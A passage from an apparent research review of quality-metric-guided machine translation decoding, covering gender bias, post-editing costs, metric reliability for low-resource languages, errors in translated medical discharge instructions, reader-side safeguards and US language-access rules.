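Zaranis and colleagues tested this by having TowerInstruct-v0.2, a translation LLM, translate gender-ambiguous sentences into six languages. They first used greedy decoding, then generated 50 candidates and reranked them with one of two QE metrics. To measure the skew, they counted how often the output contained the gendered words of the feminine reference and subtracted the count for the masculine one, so a negative number means more masculine forms. They also scored each output with COMET-22 against both references.

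| Decoding | COMET-22, feminine reference | COMET-22, masculine reference | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

Nearly all of the skew was already in the greedy output. Reranking with CometKiwi 22 made it slightly worse, while CometKiwi 23 XXL made it slightly better, and the study reports no significance test for either change. Zaranis and colleagues conclude that a biased metric can amplify the skew, but only one of the two metrics they tried did so.

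The result for CometKiwi 23 XXL is odd because it preferred masculine forms more strongly than CometKiwi 22 on sentences of this kind. Its scores may also vary more with wording, in which case the gender gap would determine fewer of the decoder's choices. The score gap between matched pairs did not predict which translations the decoder would produce. The disparity in scores is well measured, but a large effect on delivered translations is still inferred.

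### Who does the extra work

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much extra work masculine defaults create for the people who correct them. They gave 88 participants English sentences with translations by Google Translate and asked them to make only the necessary corrections, including to gender. Each participant corrected half their translations to refer to a woman and half to refer to a man, and none saw the same translation twice. Most were professional translators, but one group of 14 were Italian high-school students. Each row of the table covers 250 sentences, which different people corrected for each gender. Times are in hours and minutes.

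| Target language and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the source | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, first-person speaker, gender open | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
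| German, biographies, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

Feminine versions took a little over twice as long to edit on average and needed about three times as many edits per word. All the differences are statistically significant. The time ratio is probably somewhat too high, because sentences that nobody edited count as zero seconds even though someone had to read them, and most of those were masculine versions.

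To estimate the financial cost, Savoldi and colleagues applied two common pricing schemes to the professionals' work from English into Italian. If the price depends on the amount of editing, a feminine text costs the client €202.63 and a masculine one €177.30. This 14% difference arises because the higher rate starts at 10 edits per 100 words and the feminine texts needed 10.9, so slightly less editing would have removed it. If the price depends only on the length of the source, the client pays €177.30 either way and the translator does the additional work without pay.

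The study measured the harm caused by a masculine default, whatever the reason for that default, and did not isolate the effect of metric-guided decoding. It used one commercial system and did not compare translations selected by a metric with translations produced in another way. If reranking makes the default a little more common, as it did with CometKiwi 22, the additional harm is presumably of the same kind and much smaller. Every sentence in the texts also contained at least one gendered reference, as in a CV or biography, so the harm would be lower in most other documents.

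Automatic scores predict this burden poorly. The gap in BLEU between feminine and masculine references correlated at only −0.19 with the gap in editing, and COMET did worse.

### Languages with few human ratings

A learned metric depends on human ratings and a language model that represents the language well, and many languages lack one or both. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) identified these obstacles for African languages and also found MQM guidelines complicated to apply. It collected ratings with simpler guidelines and built a version of COMET on a language model trained for African languages.

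In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected far more rated translations, over 63,000 in 13 language pairs. They trained a new metric, also called SSA-COMET, and compared it with others on news texts. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM, received five rated examples in its prompt.

| Target language | chrF++ | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | MetricX-24 without reference | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
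|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Hausa | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.436 | 0.502 | 0.471 |
| Kikuyu | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.622 | 0.464 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| Luo | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.543 | 0.329 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Wolof | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.560 | 0.291 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.378 | 0.292 | 0.327 | 0.487 |
| Average of ten languages | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.626 | 0.625 |

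COMET-22 did worse than chrF++ in eight of the ten languages, though it usually does better than chrF++ in well-resourced languages. MetricX-24 did better than COMET-22, but it lost much of its accuracy in Luo and Wolof when it had no reference translation, and QE reranking would use it without one.

The same selection rule can therefore help one group of readers and harm another. In the illustrative arithmetic for metric bias, choosing the highest-scoring of 128 candidates improved quality over a random sample by 2.59 standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality. With COMET-22's correlations, the gain is about 1.4 standard deviations for Amharic and 0.7 for Kikuyu. If greedy decoding is 1.0 standard deviation better than a random sample in both languages, selection produces a better translation than greedy decoding in Amharic and a worse one in Kikuyu. The real gains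 are probably lower in both languages, because these correlations were measured across different sentences and up to six systems, not across one model's candidates for one sentence. The losses for Malayalam and Swahili in the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection can make translations worse even when the metric was built for the language.

More ratings raised the average correlation to 0.626 for SSA-COMET, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier metric of the same type. But SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++ on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that its underlying language model had never been trained on.

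Ratings can also be unreliable. Two annotators' scores for the same translations into Zulu had a rank correlation of only 0.107, and for Igbo it was 0.253. Li and colleagues left both languages out of the test set, so their study doesn't show how well any metric works for Zulu or Igbo.

Reference translations can be wrong too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found one Fongbe reference that was actually romanised Chinese and another that was a string of corrupted characters. A reference-based metric would mark down a correct Fongbe translation for not matching these references. Fongbe is also not among the 100 languages used to train XLM-R, the language model COMET is built on.

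Scarce data doesn't always make a metric worse. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared four metrics with native speakers' ratings of 315 translations per language. The average correlation was 0.289 for Bengali, 0.239 for Thai and 0.094 for Chinese, so the metrics did best in the language with the fewest resources of the three. Swahili and Javanese had no native-speaker ratings, so the paper could not make this comparison for them. It reports that the metrics agreed with one another about as much in those two languages as in Bengali, but metrics can also agree because they share errors. Bengali is also much better resourced than Kikuyu or Fongbe, so the Bengali result may not apply to them.

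*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) compared 29 metrics with human judgments in six Indian languages and found that translation metrics reflected fluency better than content. LLM judges agreed most closely with the human judgments. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports chrF alongside SSA-COMET because a large gap between COMET and chrF can indicate that a translation is fluent but doesn't match the source's meaning.

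There is little direct evidence on dialects. Li and colleagues left Arabic dialects out of their data because earlier work had found COMET reliable for them. But in the WMT25 results for Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, which suggests that a metric can fail to penalize the wrong variety of a language even if it scores meaning accurately.

### Gender-aware metrics

FairQE, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, corrects an existing QE metric in four steps:

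1. An LLM looks for words in the source that affect gender and decides whether the gender is open or settled.
2. It rewrites the translation in the other possible forms: feminine, masculine or neutral.
3. The QE metric scores every version, and an LLM gives its own score after comparing them.
4. The system measures the bias B from the metric's scores and combines the two, giving the LLM's score a weight of B / (1 + B).

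When the gender is ambiguous, B is five times the gap between the metric's highest and lowest scores. When the gender is known, B depends on how much higher a wrong form scores than the right one.

With CometKiwi 22, the correction raised the feminine-to-masculine score ratio from 0.983 to 0.995 in Spanish and from 0.978 to 0.986 in French. When the source specified the gender, the correct form scored higher in 74.0% of Hindi cases, up from 55.3%. When the source left the gender open, however, all the corrected ratios were still below 1. This is a bigger problem for decoding than for evaluation, as the doctor example shows. The score gap of 0.014 gives B = 0.07, so the LLM's score has a weight of under 7%. If the LLM scores both versions at 0.850, the feminine version's score rises only from 0.836 to 0.837, and the decoder still picks the masculine version every time.

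When the source leaves the gender open, a decoder could instead give the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence the same score, such as the average of their original scores. This would exactly cancel the metric's gender bias, but the model's own bias would remain. Neither this approach nor FairQE is supported by evidence from delivered translations. Both require rewriting every candidate, which would take a lot of computation for a large pool.

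### Neutral wording and offering both versions

Neutral wording avoids assigning a gender and includes people who are neither women nor men, but a system that selects translations by score will tend to discard it. In tests by Jang and colleagues, CometKiwi 23 XL scored neutral versions 4% to 6% below gendered ones, depending on the language. FairQE raised the ratio of neutral to gendered scores for MetricX-24 L in Spanish from 0.981 to 0.995 but hardly changed it for CometKiwi 22 (0.969 before and after). A developer who wants neutral translations therefore has to request them from the model and avoid using the metric to compare them with gendered ones. Readers may not welcome every neutral form, since Savoldi and colleagues note that attitudes towards them vary widely among speakers.

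If the system chose the best feminine and the best masculine candidate separately and showed both, the metric would compare only candidates of the same gender. The students in the post-editing study edited 242 of 250 sentences for a woman and 38 for a man, and they changed almost nothing except gendered words. A second version could have saved them most of that work, but this evidence is indirect because they never had two versions to choose from.

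Alternating between genders to balance the totals would not ensure equal treatment. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025), in *GENDER1PERSON*, tested how translation systems choose the gender of a first-person speaker. Even systems with balanced totals were biased in ways that differed by product category. A woman who writes about a product that the system associates with men can still be translated as a man, even if the system makes the opposite error for other products.

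Collecting more ratings is affordable for languages that have few. Li and colleagues paid each annotator about $590 for 3,300 ratings, and paid $700 for 1,500 reference translations. With two annotators, the total is roughly $1,900 per language pair, not counting recruitment, training and the researchers' time. A language like Emakhuwa also needs enough text to train the underlying language model, and that text costs more and may not exist.

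## What recipients can detect and what protects them

Patients who receive translated discharge instructions often cannot read the original, and neither can officials who read an asylum seeker's translated statement. None of the studies described below traces an injury to a translation selected by a metric. The medical studies count errors in machine translation generally, and the user studies test what people notice in faulty translations prepared by researchers. Any added risk to these readers from metric-guided decoding is therefore inferred.

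### Services that select by score

Select Translate's *Optimal Translation*, the documentation of a commercial service, describes the clearest case of selection in public use. The service collects translations from several models, uses a scoring model to rate them, and merges the highest-scoring translation of each sentence into one text. This is QE reranking with candidates from several models. The documentation recommends a strong general LLM as the scoring model. Users can replace any sentence by hand, but that helps only those who can judge the alternatives. Merging may also introduce errors, because neighbouring sentences from different models can use different terms for the same thing.

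MachineTranslation.com delivers the translation that most of its engines agree on. Its publicity, carried by Coruzant, promotes this to people who don't know the language, on the grounds that if one engine invents a detail, the others usually don't. The method resembles MBR but compares the outputs of separate engines instead of samples from one model. Like MBR, it is vulnerable to mistakes that most of the outputs share.

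Other companies use quality scores in different ways. Smartling uses them to send each text to the engine that performs best for the language pair, not to choose between finished translations. ModernMT describes quality estimation (QE) as a way to find the segments that most need a person's attention. Unbabel's *Quality-Aware Machine Translation* presents a research project that used COMET to reduce severe errors, such as writing "intoxication" instead of "food poisoning". The project aimed to make machine translation usable without human editing, even for customers who do not tolerate severe errors. Unbabel also advertises its translation product Widn.AI to health-care and legal firms and promotes its QE, but a QE score can accompany a translation without having been used to select it.

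Most of the evidence on selection comes from research systems, including the WMT entries. It is unknown what share of the translations that patients and asylum seekers receive was selected using a metric.

### What readers notice without the source

Metric-guided decoding may pose a special risk to readers who don't know the source language. Selection can favour a fluent translation over an accurate one, and these readers have little but fluency to judge by. The errors that remain after selection would then be the ones they are least likely to notice. Selection does not always favour fluency over accuracy, though, since the human evaluations disagree about whether it reduces accuracy.

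*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge translations. The researchers recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C., and asked them to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the right place, and gave a confidence rating.

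The first and last translations were correct, but the middle two had faults that differed by group. One group saw clumsy English, a second saw changes in meaning that did not affect the choice of picture, and a third saw changes that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fits a wall of sticky notes better than the decorated floor the speaker meant.

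In the table, "noticed" means that visitors rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy English | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose less accurately after a misleading translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The argument fits visitors with some Spanish best. They noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meaning, so they would miss a fluent error. Visitors with no Spanish did not rate even clumsy English any lower, although English speakers in an earlier check had recognised the problem from the English alone. If these visitors don't use clumsiness as a warning, removing it makes little difference to them, and their risk depends on how many errors in meaning the translation contains.

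That last result is uncertain. The 63 people were split into three groups, so only about 21 saw each kind of fault, and they could have noticed some errors without producing a statistically significant difference. Xiao and colleagues also took their faulty translations from LLMs and from deliberately altered Spanish sentences, so the study can't show whether errors that survive selection are harder to notice than others.

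Misleading translations did not significantly lower the visitors' confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language often rely on a bad translation because they have no way to check it, not because they believe it. Fluency still affected trust. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.81 after clumsy English, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after harmless changes in meaning. The visitors learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, but a patient who takes a wrong dose may learn of the error too late or not at all.

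Readers can catch some errors that contradict what they already know. A woman will notice that a translation refers to her as a man, although correcting it takes time. A patient who remembers being told "3 p.m." may question a letter that gives 5 p.m. Readers can't check new information this way, and most medical instructions contain some.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored 148 short sections without knowing who or what had produced each version. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care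 or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with such an error, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

All the differences except the Spanish ones are statistically significant. The examples in the scoring guide show how serious the errors could be. One translation turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube", and another left out an instruction to take rescue medication.

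These are rates of potentially harmful errors. The study did not track what happened to the families. It also doesn't state how Azure AI Translator chooses its output, so the figures describe machine translation in general and cannot be attributed to selection by a metric.

The machine translations were less fluent than the professional ones in all four languages. The gap was widest in Somali, where fluency averaged 2.08 out of 5 for the machine translations and 3.79 for the professional ones. A Somali-speaking parent could probably tell that much of the text was unreliable. If a developer began selecting translations with a metric that rewards fluency but measures meaning poorly in Somali, the text might read better and still contain most of the dangerous errors. The parent would have less reason to ask for help. A special risk here is plausible, but the Seattle study did not test it.

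Newer products may do better. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations, while the other two each produced potentially harmful translations in two categories. Most differences in overall performance were not statistically significant. Comparing whole products also cannot isolate the effect of selection.

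### Whether selection could make patients safer

Selection might also remove serious errors, but the benefit depends heavily on the method. In the 2021 evaluation by Freitag and colleagues, MBR with BLEURT cut major omissions by more than half. MBR should catch a missing line about rescue medication, as long as most of the other candidates include it. Fernandes and colleagues found slightly fewer critical errors in English-to-Russian translation with MBR or weighted reranking than with beam search, but many more with a single QE metric.

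None of these evaluations used medical instructions. A hospital could evaluate its own by having translators score greedy and selected translations of the same instructions, using Martos and colleagues' method.

Without machine translation, a family going home this evening may leave with instructions in English. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that among surveyed adults with limited English who had recently used health care, 30% had difficulty understanding a provider's instructions and 27% had difficulty filling a prescription or understanding how to use it.

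Relatives often interpret, but *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites earlier evidence that trained interpreters are more accurate than family members.

A machine translation delivered today is probably better for a Spanish-speaking family than a professional one delivered three days later, because the Seattle study found similar rates of impactful errors in both. A Somali-speaking family might be worse off with a machine translation than with the English text and a telephone interpreter, because a text in Somali can make it seem that no explanation is needed.

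### Statements for an asylum office or a court

In an asylum case, the applicant needs to understand notices and decisions, and the official needs to understand the applicant's statement. If a machine translates the statement, the applicant may be able to read only the original and the official only the translation, in which case neither can tell whether the two differ in meaning.

A small factual error can be especially damaging in an asylum statement. If selection led to a wrong year for an arrest, as it did for the musician in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment, the official might think the statement contradicts the applicant's interview and doubt the applicant's honesty. This is an inference, because the selection experiments did not use asylum statements. The Seattle error rates don't apply here, since a personal history differs greatly from medical instructions.

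In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court excluded drugs that a Kansas state trooper had found after using Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. Read literally, one version of the question meant "Can I find the car?", and the court did not accept that the driver had understood the request and freely consented. The case shows the consequences of machine translation in general, since the ruling did not depend on how Google Translate selected its output. An asylum applicant may not have a lawyer to challenge the translation, as this driver did.

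### Checks for people who read only one of the languages

Some safeguards help a person judge a translation without knowing both languages. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four of them on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. The participants had to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Of the 20 translations, 10 were safe and 10 needed review. Participants first decided alone, then decided again with one of these aids:

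- **Error highlights:** XCOMET-XXL marks suspected errors in the Spanish text.
- **LLM explanation:** Llama 3, an open LLM, assesses the translation in a few sentences.
- **Back-translation:** Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English.
- **Question table:** Llama 3 writes questions about the English text and answers them twice, from the original and from the back-translation. A different colour marks answers that disagree.

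The table shows the decisions that participants made with each aid.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| LLM explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved the participants' decisions. The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the explanations, but not significantly better than back-translation. One drawback of the highlights was that they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read.

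The question table is promising for catching errors that metrics penalise too little. For the earlier meeting notice, the question "When does the meeting begin?" would get the answers "3 p.m." and "5 p.m.", making the error plain even if it barely changed a metric's score. But the system generated fewer than three questions per text on average, so it can miss details. The back-translation can also introduce errors or hide them.

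Even with the question table, participants made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. Participants in every group except the explanation group were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The bad translations were human translations with artificial errors, so the results may differ for the errors that real systems make.

Earlier results on back-translation are mixed. According to Ki and colleagues, Zouhar and colleagues (2021) found that back-translation made users more confident even when it did not make their decisions more accurate. Mehandru and colleagues (2023) found that, in clinical settings, it helped users detect critical errors better than quality estimation (QE) scores did.

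All of this evidence concerns the person who sends the translation. A recipient who cannot read the source language gets no help from a back-translation into it. Ki and colleagues outline a version of the question table for recipients but have not tested it. For now, the hospital or public office is better able to check a translation than the person who receives it.

### Human review and declining to translate

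A qualified translator who compares the translation with the source can catch errors that a metric misses. In the Seattle study, professional translations had far fewer impactful errors than machine translations in three of the four languages, but still had them in 7% to 20% of sections. The professionals translated from scratch, so the study did not measure how many errors a reviewer would find in machine output. A reviewer can easily approve a smooth sentence with one wrong digit, especially after reading the translation first and only glancing at the source.

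A service can also decline to translate individual texts or a whole language. Refusing individual texts requires a reliable estimate of which translations are bad, which a metric with blind spots cannot provide. The decision is easier for a whole language. With impactful errors in 92% of Somali sections, the hospital would have good reason to withhold all unreviewed Somali translations from that system. Participants in the study by Ki and colleagues faced a similar choice when they could send a translation for bilingual review, though the study did not examine refusal by the system.

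Refusal protects the patient only if the hospital offers something else, such as an interpreter. Otherwise, the patient goes home with English instructions.

### When the metric that chose the text also gives the warning

A service can display a warning when a translation's QE score falls below a threshold. But if the same metric selected the translation, the warning is not independent evidence, and selection makes warnings rarer even if the delivered translations are no better. Suppose one random candidate in five scores below the threshold, and the service delivers the highest-scoring of eight candidates. It would then display a warning only when all eight score below the threshold. If the scores were independent, the probability of this would be 0.2⁸, or about 2.6 in a million. The real rate would be much higher because a difficult sentence lowers the scores of all its candidates together.

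The warning will also miss the errors that matter most here. If a candidate with the wrong hour was chosen because the metric barely penalises wrong numbers, a warning based on the same metric will not flag the number. A low score is still useful because it means that even the best candidate rated poorly, but a high score gives little reassurance.

A different metric can catch errors that the decoding metric misses, as CometKiwi23-XXL did with the false "not in stock" translation, but related metrics often make the same errors. Whichever metric is used for warnings, the developer should set its threshold using human ratings of metric-selected translations, because a threshold set on ordinary output will be too lenient.

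If human reviewers see only low-scoring segments, a segment that the metric overrates reaches the patient unreviewed. A hospital could reduce this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of high-scoring segments and every segment that contains a dose, date or name.

General warnings that a machine translation may contain errors avoid the problem of independence, but they don't tell readers which words to doubt. The museum visitors who couldn't check a translation would still be unable to. A warning is more useful if it gives the phone number of someone who can explain the text in the reader's language.

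### What US law requires

US health-care law contains an explicit duty of human review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including those that receive federal funding. The regulation that implements it appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, current to 20 July 2026. A hospital or other covered organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result in any of these circumstances:

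- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions that include doses or warning signs clearly meet at least one condition. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026), many health-care documents meet at least one. The regulation makes no exception for translations with a high quality score, so a metric cannot replace the reviewer.

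The regulation also requires language services to be timely, which is hard to reconcile with review that takes days. According to Sheppard Mullin, a December 2024 letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lets hospitals use a machine translation in an emergency if a translator can't check it in time, but a translator must review it as soon as practicable. An ordinary discharge on a busy evening would probably not qualify as an emergency. The letter also advises warning patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors.

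Other parts of the legal framework are changing. A federal court vacated the gender-identity provisions of the same 2024 rule in October 2025, and LeadingAge reports that HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. The clause on machine translation was still in the regulations the following month. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later change under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer find discrimination from disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than another but no intent is proven. The effect on complaints about language services is uncertain.

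State laws mostly require disclosure. Sheppard Mullin reports that Texas requires health-care providers to disclose the use of AI in services or treatment, and that California requires AI communications that no person has reviewed to carry a disclaimer. A stricter California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the legal definition of a qualified translator. It was pending in the state senate in May 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) does not include it among the five main health-care AI bills that reached the governor in September.

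The federal review rule applies only to health programmes. It does not require a translator to check an asylum applicant's machine-translated statement, even though a single wrong date could affect the decision.
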